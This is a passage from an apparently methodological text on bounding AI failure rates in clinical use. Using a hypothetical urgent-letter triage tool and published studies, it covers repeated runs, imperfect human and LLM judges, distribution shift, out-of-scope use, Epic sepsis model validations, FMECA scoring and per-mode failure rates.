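Suppose the letter tool misses 5% of urgent letters. It might always miss the same one in 20, or it might miss each urgent letter on one run in 20. Running the tool once on many letters gives a fair estimate of the 5% in either case, but doesn't show which case it is. If it's the second and the runs are independent, a hospital could cut the miss rate to 0.25% by running every letter twice and accepting a flag from either run. In the first case, the second run wouldn't help.

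*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) ran a medication-review system ten times on each patient's record. Only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%) got highly consistent assessments. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the actions of a clinical agent, a language model that can act in a records system, for example by ordering a test. They ran each task five times with identical inputs. With the larger of their two models at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, but in 26 of those it did so in only some runs. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark scored all five runs as failures, although the agent had done materially different things.

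Both models were small and compressed to run on local hardware, and Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their rates don't generalise. At a temperature near zero, the same model was inconsistent about placing the order in only one of 21 tasks. Their warning about counting applies more widely, because the share of tasks that go wrong at least once can only rise as the number of runs increases. If each answer fails 10% of the time, 41% of tasks will show a failure within five runs and 65% within ten. This share therefore can't be compared between studies that used different numbers of runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend also reporting how often two runs of the same task disagree, which doesn't grow with the number of runs.

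Sampling more responses to the same prompts still doesn't add test cases. Kaur gives the example of a model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts that drew a harmful response. Readers can't use those figures to calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to a user who receives one response.

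### When the reviewer misses a failure

Let s be the reviewer's sensitivity, meaning the share of real failures that the reviewer catches, and let f be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly marks as failures. If the true failure rate is p, the rate that ends up in the test report is

recorded rate = sp + f(1 − p).

The recorded rate is never less than sp. If the test puts an upper bound b on the recorded rate, the true rate is at most b/s. False alarms can make this bound higher than necessary but can't make it too low.

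The letter tool's reviewer catches nine in ten misses, so s = 0.9. If r = 0.2 describes the misses that the reviewer records, the bound rises from 6.9% to 7.6%. Although nobody has found a missed letter, the bound is then more than 50% higher than the original 4.9%.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of s, which needs its own test. The usual method is to plant known failures and count how many the reviewer finds. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested automated reviewers this way, using paired correct and faulty records of an agent's actions across eight types of clinical error. The reviewers needed to see what the records system had returned to catch errors that the agent's final answer could hide. For the letter tool, suppose the reviewer's 90% came from finding 18 of 20 planted misses. We can then say with 95% confidence only that s is above 72%,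 and dividing by 72% gives 9.6%. The calculation now uses two bounds, each of which can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined confidence is guaranteed only to be at least 90%.

A sensitivity of 90% may also be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. Assuming a reviewer that weak would raise the letter tool's 6.9% to between 21% and 27%.

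Scores can also cluster by reviewer. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe, which is software that drafts notes from the recorded consultation. They used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them, about 11 each, so one lenient physician affects a whole batch of ratings.

### Language models as judges

Clinicians are expensive, so developers increasingly use a second language model, called a judge, to score the first model's outputs. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges detect omissions from clinical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes, each a clean note and a copy with one fact removed, added or altered, and gave the judge the transcript of the consultation.

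Eight ordinary judge designs scored the note with the added or altered fact below its clean twin 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For missing facts the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. In use, a judge sees one note with no twin to compare it with. Under that condition, the best of the scored designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones. When s and f are this close, the formula gives almost the same recorded rate whatever p is, so the judge's count is almost useless for estimating how often facts go missing.

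The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of clean notes, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively. Even with the second version, a bound would have to be multiplied by 2.7 to account for missed omissions. Fox and colleagues chose the flagging rules for these two methods after seeing the results. They also ran the eight ordinary designs without letting the model reason at length, and a judge from another model family did somewhat better on single notes. They work at Composo, which runs its own judge in production, although that judge also did badly on omissions.

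Other comparisons found much higher agreement with clinicians, mostly where the judge had a closed question to answer. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found 93.1% agreement with physicians on answers to patients' questions about surgery, and a kappa of 0.852, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 with a consensus of clinicians on chatbot conversations about suicide risk. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, agreement between a judge and an ophthalmologist was 0.788 on whether answers were accurate but only 0.436 on whether they were complete. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* found low consistency with radiologists, from 0.37 to 0.55, when six models checked for hallucinations.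 The models missed some hallucinations and reported others that did not exist.

*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern. The adequate results in safety-critical settings came mostly from classification tasks, where errors of omission can't occur. The letter tool also does classification, which is in its favour, but a judge checking it would still have to notice the one line that makes a letter urgent.

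High agreement doesn't guarantee high sensitivity. If five notes in 100 contain a failure, a judge that passes every note agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero. Kappa would also be zero for that judge, but kappa doesn't provide the s that the correction needs. Consistency doesn't guarantee high sensitivity either. The judge in the NHS medication study was much more consistent than the system it was judging, but a judge can make the same mistake every time.

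Judges can also call safe responses unsafe. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the main judge called 44% of 120 responses unsafe, while the majority of clinicians called 6.7% unsafe. The judge flagged every response the clinicians considered unsafe, but they agreed with only 15% of its flags. The clinicians' 6.7% is about eight responses, and catching eight out of eight shows only that the sensitivity is above 69%. The paper describes this set as too small to measure sensitivity and adds another with more unsafe responses.

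*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets a judge decline the cases it is unsure about and uses labelled examples to put an exact bound on the error rate among the verdicts it does give. Its experiments used general-knowledge questions, not clinical ones. The method bounds both kinds of error together, so a developer who wants s would have to apply the same calculation to known failures only.

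### Errors in the reference standard

All of these comparisons treat the clinicians as right. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* had eight clinicians sort 30 written cases into three risk classes, and their kappa against the agreed answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. A single clinician from that group could be an excellent reference standard or a nearly useless one. Written records have the same problem. When Fox and colleagues used language models to audit 53 clinician-written notes from PriMock, every note differed materially from its transcript, with 10.7 discrepancies on average. That is about twice the human error count that Asgari and colleagues used for comparison, although the two counts used different standards.

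A measured failure rate can depend more on how strict the reviewer is than on which system is reviewed. For *One note in three* (2026), the same group ran three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and had two language models try to refute every suspected error. This strict review confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. When the group reviewed a fifth of the notes again under a more lenient standard of proof, with the same model and evidence, the share of suspected errors confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of those notes had a confirmed failure. A physician looked at nine suspected errors that the strict review had rejected and thought all nine were genuine. A scribe's failure rate therefore means little without the reviewer's instructions.

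For the letter tool, the reference standard also determines which letters count as urgent. If the panel wrongly labels an urgent letter as routine, that letter never enters the 60, and the tool's failure to flag it is scored as correct. Dividing by s doesn't correct for this, because s measures how well the reviewer spots misses among letters already known to be urgent. The letters that mislead a panel may well mislead the tool too, so the developers would need a second panel, or a record of what later happened to the patients, to find them.

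## Whether the tested inputs resemble the patients met in use

After allowing for clustered letters and an imperfect reviewer, the letter tool's developers can claim that it misses at most 7.6% of urgent letters. The claim covers letters like the 60 they tested, which were all about adults. In use, one urgent letter in five is about a child. The usual term for such a difference between the inputs tested and those met in use is distribution shift.

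### A clean test of the wrong letters

Kaur's counterexample is a system that fails on every input in one region and nowhere else. Suppose the tool misses every urgent letter that arrives as a photograph of handwriting and flags all other urgent letters. In the archive that supplied the test, one urgent letter in 1,000 is such a photograph. A test of 60 urgent letters has a 94% chance (0.999⁶⁰) of including none of these photographs, in which case the tool gets a perfect score. If a new clinic has no scanner and sends half of its urgent letters as photographs of handwriting, the tool will miss half of that clinic's urgent cases.

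In this example, the 7.6% bound is correct for the archive, where the tool misses only 0.1% of urgent letters, but it doesn't apply to the new clinic, which receives a different mix of letters. A larger test from the same archive would help only slowly, since it takes 2,995 urgent letters to have a 95% chance of including even one photograph. If the archive held no photographs, a sample of any size would miss the problem.

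To say anything about the new clinic, the developers need an assumption that links its letters to the tested ones.

### Assumptions that restore a bound

The most direct link is the operational profile. If the inputs fall into groups, the failure rate in use is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where w is a group's share of the inputs in use and p is the failure rate within that group. Replacing each p with its upper bound gives an upper bound on the whole. For the letter tool, adults have a share of 0.8 and a bound of 7.6%. Nobody tested an urgent letter about a child, so the only safe bound for children is 100%:

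0.8 × 7.6% + 0.2 × 100% = 26.1%.

The bound over all urgent letters is therefore about 26%, and 20 percentage points of that come from the children. Testing more adults can't bring it below 20%. But if the developers also tested 60 urgent letters about children, with the same clustering and the same reviewer, and recorded no misses, the children's bound would fall to 7.6% and the overall bound would fall too. Combining two bounds would again lower the guaranteed confidence to 90%. Only 12 letters in 1,000 are both urgent and about a child, so the developers would need to collect about 5,000 letters at the usual mix to find 60.

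This calculation assumes that the shares are right and that, within each group, the tested letters resemble those in use. The second assumption is easy to overlook when the groups are as broad as "adults". Coleman (2026) makes this point about medical images in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy organisation. A data set can have the right mix of ages and ethnic groups but contain images that are all much alike. A patient with unusual features may then be at risk even if their group is well represented. Coleman proposes software that compares each new image with a device's training and test images and warns the doctor when it is an outlier. The warning would mean that the test evidence may not apply to that patient, though the device could still be right.

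A cap on how much more common any kind of input becomes also restores a bound, without anyone having to name the groups. Let Q(A) be the share of test inputs that fall in a set A, and P(A) the share of inputs in use. If P(A) ≤ c × Q(A) for every set A, this holds for the set of inputs on which the system fails, so

failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in testing.

With c = 2, the letter tool's bound doubles to 15.2%. From c = 14 upwards, the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%. The photographs show that the worst case can happen. They are 500 times as common at the new clinic as in the archive, and 500 times the archive's miss rate of 0.1% is exactly the clinic's miss rate of 50%. For children there is no cap, because none of the tested urgent letters were about children. The cap is also hard to defend, since it has to hold for kinds of letter that nobody has thought of.

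The remaining link is total variation distance. This is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between a set's share in use and its share in testing. If the distance is d, then

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing + d.

If the tested adults are like the adults in use, children are the only difference, and d = 0.2. The bound is then 27.6%, slightly worse than 26.1% because this formula ignores that adults make up only 80% of the letters in use. When failures are rare, a cap c is more useful than a distance d. With c = 2, the developers can get back to the original bound by testing about twice as many letters, but with d = 0.01, no amount of testing brings the bound below 1%.

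The developers also can't simply measure d. Hardly any two letters are identical, so two samples of letters barely overlap, and a direct calculation gives a distance near 1 even when both samples come from the same clinic. The developers could instead calculate d from a few features, such as age and clinic, but the result may be lower than the distance between the full letters and can never be higher, so it isn't safe to use in the formula.

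All three links also assume that both places use the same standard for whether an output on a given letter is a failure. If one hospital treats a suspicious mole as urgent and another treats it as routine, the tool can have different miss rates at the two hospitals even on identical letters. The inference from test to use also fails if the system behaves differently when tested, however closely the test inputs match those in use.

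### Use outside the intended scope

The developers could limit their claim to urgent letters about adults, and the bound of 7.6% would then apply again. The hospital would still have to keep children's letters away from the tool, and it might not always succeed.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put this possibility into the failure rate itself. If b is the bound from testing within the intended scope and u is the probability that a given use falls outside it, then

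failure rate in use ≤ b(1 − u) + u.

The formula counts every use outside the scope as a failure. Kläs and colleagues choose this worst case because there are infinitely many inputs outside the scope and nobody can test a representative sample of them. With u = 0.2, the formula again gives the letter tool's 26.1%.

Their own example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. It may miss at most 0.2% of them, and they want 99.99% confidence that it meets this target. It can miss up to 148 of 100,000 test images of stop signs and meet the target. But the component would be used outside this scope if the car crossed into France or Germany redesigned its signs. They estimate the probability of such use at 0.05%, based on past vehicle locations, recorded images and the rate at which signs change. That leaves about 0.15% for failures within the scope, which reduces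 the number of misses allowed in the test to roughly 105 by the same calculation. The probability of leaving the scope also rises with time since the test, so a component that stays in service longer would need an even stricter test.

Suppose the hospital's software filters letters by date of birth and sends children's letters to a clerk, but lets one in 50 of them through to the letter tool. Children then account for 0.5% of the urgent letters that reach the tool, and the formula gives a bound of 8.1%, close to the 7.6% for adults alone.

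The weak point is u. Kläs and colleagues say that statistics alone usually can't provide it, so experts need to estimate it, and their estimates should be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence. An expert's estimate seems unlikely to support a 99.99% claim. A 95% claim leaves more room for error, and the hospital can check a filter like the one above by counting the children's letters that get past it.

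### Estimating failures cell by cell

Splitting letters into adults and children is a coarse form of a method that Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed for classifiers, which are systems that sort inputs into categories. They want the probability λ that a classifier gets the next input wrong, when that input comes from the operational profile. They cut the space of possible inputs into m small cells and write

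λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier misclassifies an input from that cell. The four-step demonstration uses labelled points in a square, so each input is just two numbers.

1. Choose the size of the cells. All the inputs in a cell should have the same right answer, so the cells have to be smaller than the gap between points with different labels. Dong and colleagues estimated a limit of 0.004013 from their data and made each cell 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
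2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. They used kernel density estimation, which puts a small smooth bump on every collected data point and adds the bumps together. The height of the result at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives Opᵢ.
3. Estimate the failure probability in each cell. They drew random points from the cell, ran the classifier on them and counted the wrong answers. The right answer came from the labelled data points in the cell. If there were none, they took the classifier's own most common answer as right. If the labels in a cell conflicted, they set its failure probability to 1.
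4. Multiply and add. The uncertainty in each estimate carries through to the total, which then has an upper bound of its own.

The method gave a λ of 0.49%, compared with 0.30% if every cell had the same weight. The weighted figure is higher because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the border between categories, where inputs were also most common. But on a standard set of handwritten digits, weighting gave a much lower failure rate than the plain average.

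There are two reasons to be wary of the 0.49%. The published 97.5% upper bound, 0.4899%, is barely above the estimate. It also doesn't match the method's formula, which adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate and gives about 0.88% with the variance printed in the paper. Either the printed variance is actually a standard deviation or the published bound is too low.

The other reason is the rule for cells without labelled data, which can only lower the estimate. Under this rule, a classifier that gets every input in an unlabelled region wrong receives a perfect score there, because its answers are consistent. Without labelled photographs, the rule would therefore not detect the letter tool's failure on them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption where such regions exist, and suggest paying people to label more inputs there.

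The method also assumes that the collected data follow the operational profile. Dong and colleagues say this may well be false, because developers usually balance training data across categories so that the system does well on all of them. Estimating the profile doesn't require labels, so a hospital could use its ordinary incoming letters without asking a panel to judge them, and keep the expensive labelled letters for estimating failure rates.

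The larger difficulty is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values that describe an input. With 250 divisions per value, two values give 62,500 cells and ten give about 10²⁴. In one case study by Dong and colleagues, each underwater camera image has 196,608 values. For images, they therefore used a neural network to compress each one to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the profile from those numbers, and tested small neighbourhoods around a random sample of the images they had.

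This makes the calculation possible, but the neighbourhoods all surround images already in the collection, so the estimate leaves out any kind of image the collection lacks. The calculation also treats errors in the profile and in the neighbourhood failure rates as negligible. Dong and colleagues list learning an accurate profile from sparse, high-dimensional data as an open problem.

Letters would be even harder to divide into cells. The cells rely on a pattern that earlier researchers found in image collections, where pictures of different things are well separated. Text has no such separation. "Chest pain" and "no chest pain" differ by one word but may call for different urgency, so a cell with a single right answer might have to be so small that it held only one letter. For the letter tool, a few broad groups with a proper test in each are probably the best anyone can do.

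### Benchmark prompts and ordinary queries

Researchers can check whether two sets of inputs look alike even when nobody can calculate a cap or a distance. Kaur compared the AdvBench prompts, the similar HarmBench collection, and 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity in two ways. One is based on the words two texts share, with more weight given to rare words. The other uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.

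The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 on the word measure and 0.19 on the neural measure. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. A model with a clean result on these prompts has therefore been tested on text unlike the real queries.

The real queries show ordinary use, but a public chatbot also receives misuse and deliberate attacks, which the benchmarks imitate. Kaur points out that the benchmarks could therefore be far from ordinary use but close to real attacks. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a check, and she thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks.

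Her other comparisons are harder to interpret. On two measures of distance between whole collections, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the ordinary queries. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks together don't show what users send, which seems right. The distances fit less well with her description of the benchmarks as partly redundant. None of these numbers can go into the formulas above, because a similarity of 0.057 is neither a cap nor a total variation distance. They are a reason to doubt that benchmark results hold in use, but they don't show how much worse a model would do.

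### One sepsis model in many hospitals

External validation means testing a system on patients from places that did not supply its development data. Many medical devices reach hospitals with little clinical testing of any kind. Coleman cites a study of 903 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found reports of clinical performance studies for only about half of them at the time of authorisation. A quarter had no such study, according to their documents.

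The Epic Sepsis Model is an exception because several groups have checked it. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018 to warn hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

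Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). At an alert threshold of 6, it caught 33% of sepsis cases.

Differences between the patients may not explain the whole gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a study author says that Epic defined sepsis and its timing differently, using billing codes, and that its analysis wasn't wrong. He considers that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The assumption that failure is defined the same way in both places therefore didn't hold, and no weighting of patients could have corrected for that.

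Later studies also found large differences between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval lies below Epic's range. Nine of the sites were hospitals in a single study, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 (0.54 to 0.55) to 0.72 (0.71 to 0.72). The hospitals with the lowest and highest results each supplied more than 170,000 patients, so chance can't explain the difference.

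The pooled interval describes the average across sites, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model could easily misread it as the range to expect for its own patients. Five of the 11 sites fall outside it. A rough 95% interval for one further hospital, calculated from the spread of the 11 results, runs from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.79, which is as good as Epic said. Even this interval assumes that the new hospital resembles the 11, two of which are the same Michigan hospital at different times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a similar range for published validations, from 0.47 to 0.83.

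Performance doesn't always fall in new hospitals. Patel and colleagues also pooled seven studies of Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die. The AUROC was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. But for Epic's end-of-life index, the AUROC was 0.76 (0.67 to 0.83), compared with 0.89 (0.89 to 0.90) at Epic's sites. A buyer couldn't have predicted from the developer's figures which index would perform worse in new hospitals.

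Epic replaced the sepsis model in 2022 with a second version that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems after each had tuned the new version and switched it on. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 (0.81 to 0.83) at Michigan to 0.92 (0.92 to 0.93) at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results at some hospitals were better than the developer's figures. The new version did better at every site than the old one, which ran silently on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

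The sites still differed, and these differences affect the alert threshold more than the AUROC suggests. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the encounters that triggered an alert involved sepsis, depending on the site. Some of this variation may come from the tuning, since each site was in effect running its own version of the model. Wong and colleagues suggest that the mix of patients also contributes. The model did better at sites where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department. That share was 39% at Michigan and 60% at MetroHealth. Four sites are too few to confirm this explanation, but differences in the operational profile would produce this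 pattern if sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to detect.

The headline figures also leave out patients for whom the model had no usable score. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, as in the formula of Kläs and colleagues, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to 42%. That is a strict way to count, since doctors may recognise many of these patients without help, but a hospital that expects alerts for 60% of its sepsis patients would get fewer. The study also included only patients aged 18 or over, so a children's hospital would need its own validation before relying on these results.

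## Testing for particular failure modes

A hospital that knows the letter tool's overall miss rate still doesn't know which urgent letters it misses. The tool might overlook an urgent line at the end of a long letter, misread "no longer able to swallow", or fail on photographs of handwriting. Each of these failure modes, or describable ways of failing, calls for a different precaution.

### Random samples and directed searches

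Testers can draw a random sample of ordinary letters and count how often a failure mode occurs. They can also choose or write letters that seem likely to cause the failure.

A random sample gives an estimate of the failure rate and an upper bound on it. A directed search can show that a failure exists, but its hit rate (the share of its inputs that cause a failure) isn't the failure rate in use. The tool in the earlier example misses every urgent letter sent as a photograph of handwriting. Suppose testers who suspect the problem send it 20 such photographs, and it misses all 20. The hit rate is 100%, whereas the miss rate in use is 0.1% for the archive and 50% for the new clinic. To calculate either miss rate from the hit rate, the testers need to know what share of urgent letters arrive as photographs.

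They also need the 20 photographs to be a fair sample, which directed searches often don't produce. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes a procedure for building a test set out of difficult inputs. Engineers look for gaps in the existing set, such as a missing combination of weather and lighting, and collect images to fill them. They then check whether the system's measured performance falls, which means that the new images are good tests. It fell for both a stop-sign detector and a railway-track detector. The engineers favour inputs because the system fails on them, so the hit rate partly measures how well they search.

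A directed search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because the system may be sound or the testers may have looked in the wrong places. If the testers define a group of inputs in advance and sample from it at random, the usual bound on the failure rate applies to that group. For example, 20 randomly drawn photographs without a miss would give a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the miss rate for photographs.

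Feier, Kocaman and colleagues ran eleven models on 690 medical scenarios, many of which they had made harder with missing context or conflicting details (*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*). Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored 0 on at least one scenario, and on at most three given the published standard deviation of 0.070. A single zero shows that the model can fail completely on a medical scenario. But one to three zeros in 690 isn't a failure rate for ordinary clinical questions, because the scenarios were deliberately harder.

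### Ranking the modes

Testers can't look for every possible failure, so they need a way to choose which ones to test for. The standard method is failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). Aerospace and car engineers use it widely, and hospitals have used the closely related FMEA since the early 1990s. A team with mixed expertise carries out the analysis in five steps.

1. Map the process. For the letter tool, this runs from the arrival of a letter to the moment a clinician reads it.
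2. List the ways each step can fail, with their causes and effects.
3. Score each failure mode for severity, likelihood and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. A high detectability score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure.
4. Multiply the three scores and rank the modes by the result, called the risk priority number.
5. Change the process to deal with the highest-ranked modes, and test the changes.

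*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to clinical summaries written by language models. A panel of eight experts used the literature and brainstorming to draw up a final list of 14 failure modes, and rewrote the three scales with five points each. Reviewers then applied the framework to 36 discharge summaries, which the open model GPT-OSS 120B had written from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

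Some teams, such as the one in *Risk Management in Magnetic Resonance*, decide their scores by unanimous agreement, which hides any differences of opinion. Bednarczyk and colleagues had reviewers work independently so they could measure agreement. By the second round, agreement was moderate to substantial on which failures were present and good on severity and detectability. This shows that different people can apply the list in much the same way, though they could still agree on a wrong score.

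Four patients are also too few to support a likelihood score. For a failure mode that never appeared in the 36 summaries, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 8.0% if the summaries were independent, and 53% if each patient's summaries always passed or failed together.

Testing can inform the likelihood score better than the other scores, but supporting a low score takes a great deal of testing. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses a likelihood scale that runs from "failure unlikely", below 0.01%, to "failures inevitable", above 5%. The letter tool's bound for adults is 7.6%, which doesn't rule out "failures inevitable". Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, so a score at the bottom of the scale will nearly always be a judgement. In the paper's example of machine learning that detects lesions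 in cancer patients' scans, one failure scores only 3 for likelihood, but 8 for severity and 10 for detectability, for a product of 240. It ranks high mainly because nobody later in the process is likely to notice it.

Multiplying the scores is the weakest step. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. A mild, common failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 8 for detectability has a product of 192, and so does a severe, rarer one that scores 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second. A team could avoid the worst effects of this by reviewing every mode with a high severity score, whatever its product.

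Testers can also build the list from failures that have already happened. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, reviewers examined every faulty analysis and sorted the 178 failures they found in 148 patients into five categories. A clinician then rated the harm each failure would probably cause if someone followed the system's recommendation without further review. Such a list can include failures that no panel would have thought of, but it omits any that didn't occur in the sample.

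### Failure rates by mode

Two systems with the same overall failure rate can fail in different ways. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences using 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital. They gave each case to each of six models three times. Two emergency physicians scored every answer from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, next steps and treatment, and an answer failed if its average score on any of these was 3 or lower.

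Each of the three groups of cases represented a different failure mode: not recognising a rare disease, anchoring (sticking to a misleading first impression), and overlooking harm caused by treatment. The table shows the number of failures out of the total number of answers, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Rare disease | Anchoring | Treatment harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
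| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 of 66 | 7 of 72 | 2 of 33 | 13 of 171 (7.6%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6 of 66 | 5 of 72 | 2 of 33 | 13 of 171 (7.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 of 66 | 5 of 72 | 5 of 33 | 21 of 171 (12.3%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 19 of 66 | 19 of 72 | 6 of 33 | 44 of 171 (25.7%) |
| Grok 4 | 22 of 66 | 17 of 72 | 6 of 33 | 45 of 171 (26.3%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 25 of 66 | 16 of 72 | 11 of 33 | 52 of 171 (30.4%) |

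Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 differ by only two answers on rare diseases and two on anchoring. These gaps hardly support Liu and colleagues' description of the two models as having divergent vulnerabilities behind an identical overall rate. If the models were equally good at rare diseases, a gap of two or more would still occur about 62% of the time, even with 66 independent answers each. The gap between DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 on rare diseases, 6 failures against 25, is much harder to explain by chance.

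The 66 rare-disease answers weren't independent either, because they came from 22 cases with three answers each. The published interval for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.4% to 14.6%, treats them as 66 separate trials. In the study's analysis, about a quarter of the variation in total scores came from the case or from how a particular model handled it. If failures are correlated to the same degree (r = 0.25), the design effect is 1.5 and the 66 answers are equivalent to about 44 independent ones. The interval then runs from about 2% to 17%. If all three answers to a case always passed or failed together, its upper end would be about 24%.

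The categories are also based on the type of case, not the type of error, so a model that names the rare disease but recommends a poor treatment still counts as failing at rare-disease recognition. To find out how often a model fails to recognise rare diseases, a hospital would have to use the diagnosis scores alone.

Taking severity into account can also change how models rank. Liu and colleagues called an answer dangerous if it scored 2 or lower on any dimension. GPT-5.1 gave the largest number of dangerous answers, 12 of 162. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 gave 11 each, although their overall failure rates in the table were higher. As Liu and colleagues say, one extra dangerous answer is not enough reason to choose between the models.

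Figures for the harmful share of errors have a similar problem. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about preparing for a bowel examination. Raters called an error harmful if following the advice could plausibly spoil the preparation, break a medication or fasting rule, or lead to a cancelled procedure. Of the four models rated, OpenAI's o3 made the fewest errors, but 11 of its 17 errors (65%) were harmful. Mistral Large made the most errors, and 37 of its 114 (32%) were harmful.

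Patients would see harmful replies less often from o3 (10 of 231 replies, or 4.3%) than from Mistral (33 of 251, or 13.1%). The harmful share of o3's errors is high largely because it made so few harmless ones, so that share doesn't show that o3 is the more dangerous of the two. GPT-4.1 had a lower harmful share than o3, 11 of 28 errors, but nearly the same rate of harmful replies, 9 in 250.

Reducing errors may not reduce harm by much. Kaumenova and colleagues tested a filter in which a second model checked each reply and, if it seemed wrong, replaced it with advice to contact the clinic. For GPT-4.1, this cut wrong replies from 23 to 15 but harmful ones only from 9 to 8. Many of the harmful errors were omissions, such as not mentioning that the patient needs a driver. The rates also depend on an artificial mix of questions, because each model played the patient as well as the adviser, and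 the study made conversations set in the last five days before the procedure twice as frequent as earlier ones.

### Planted falsehoods

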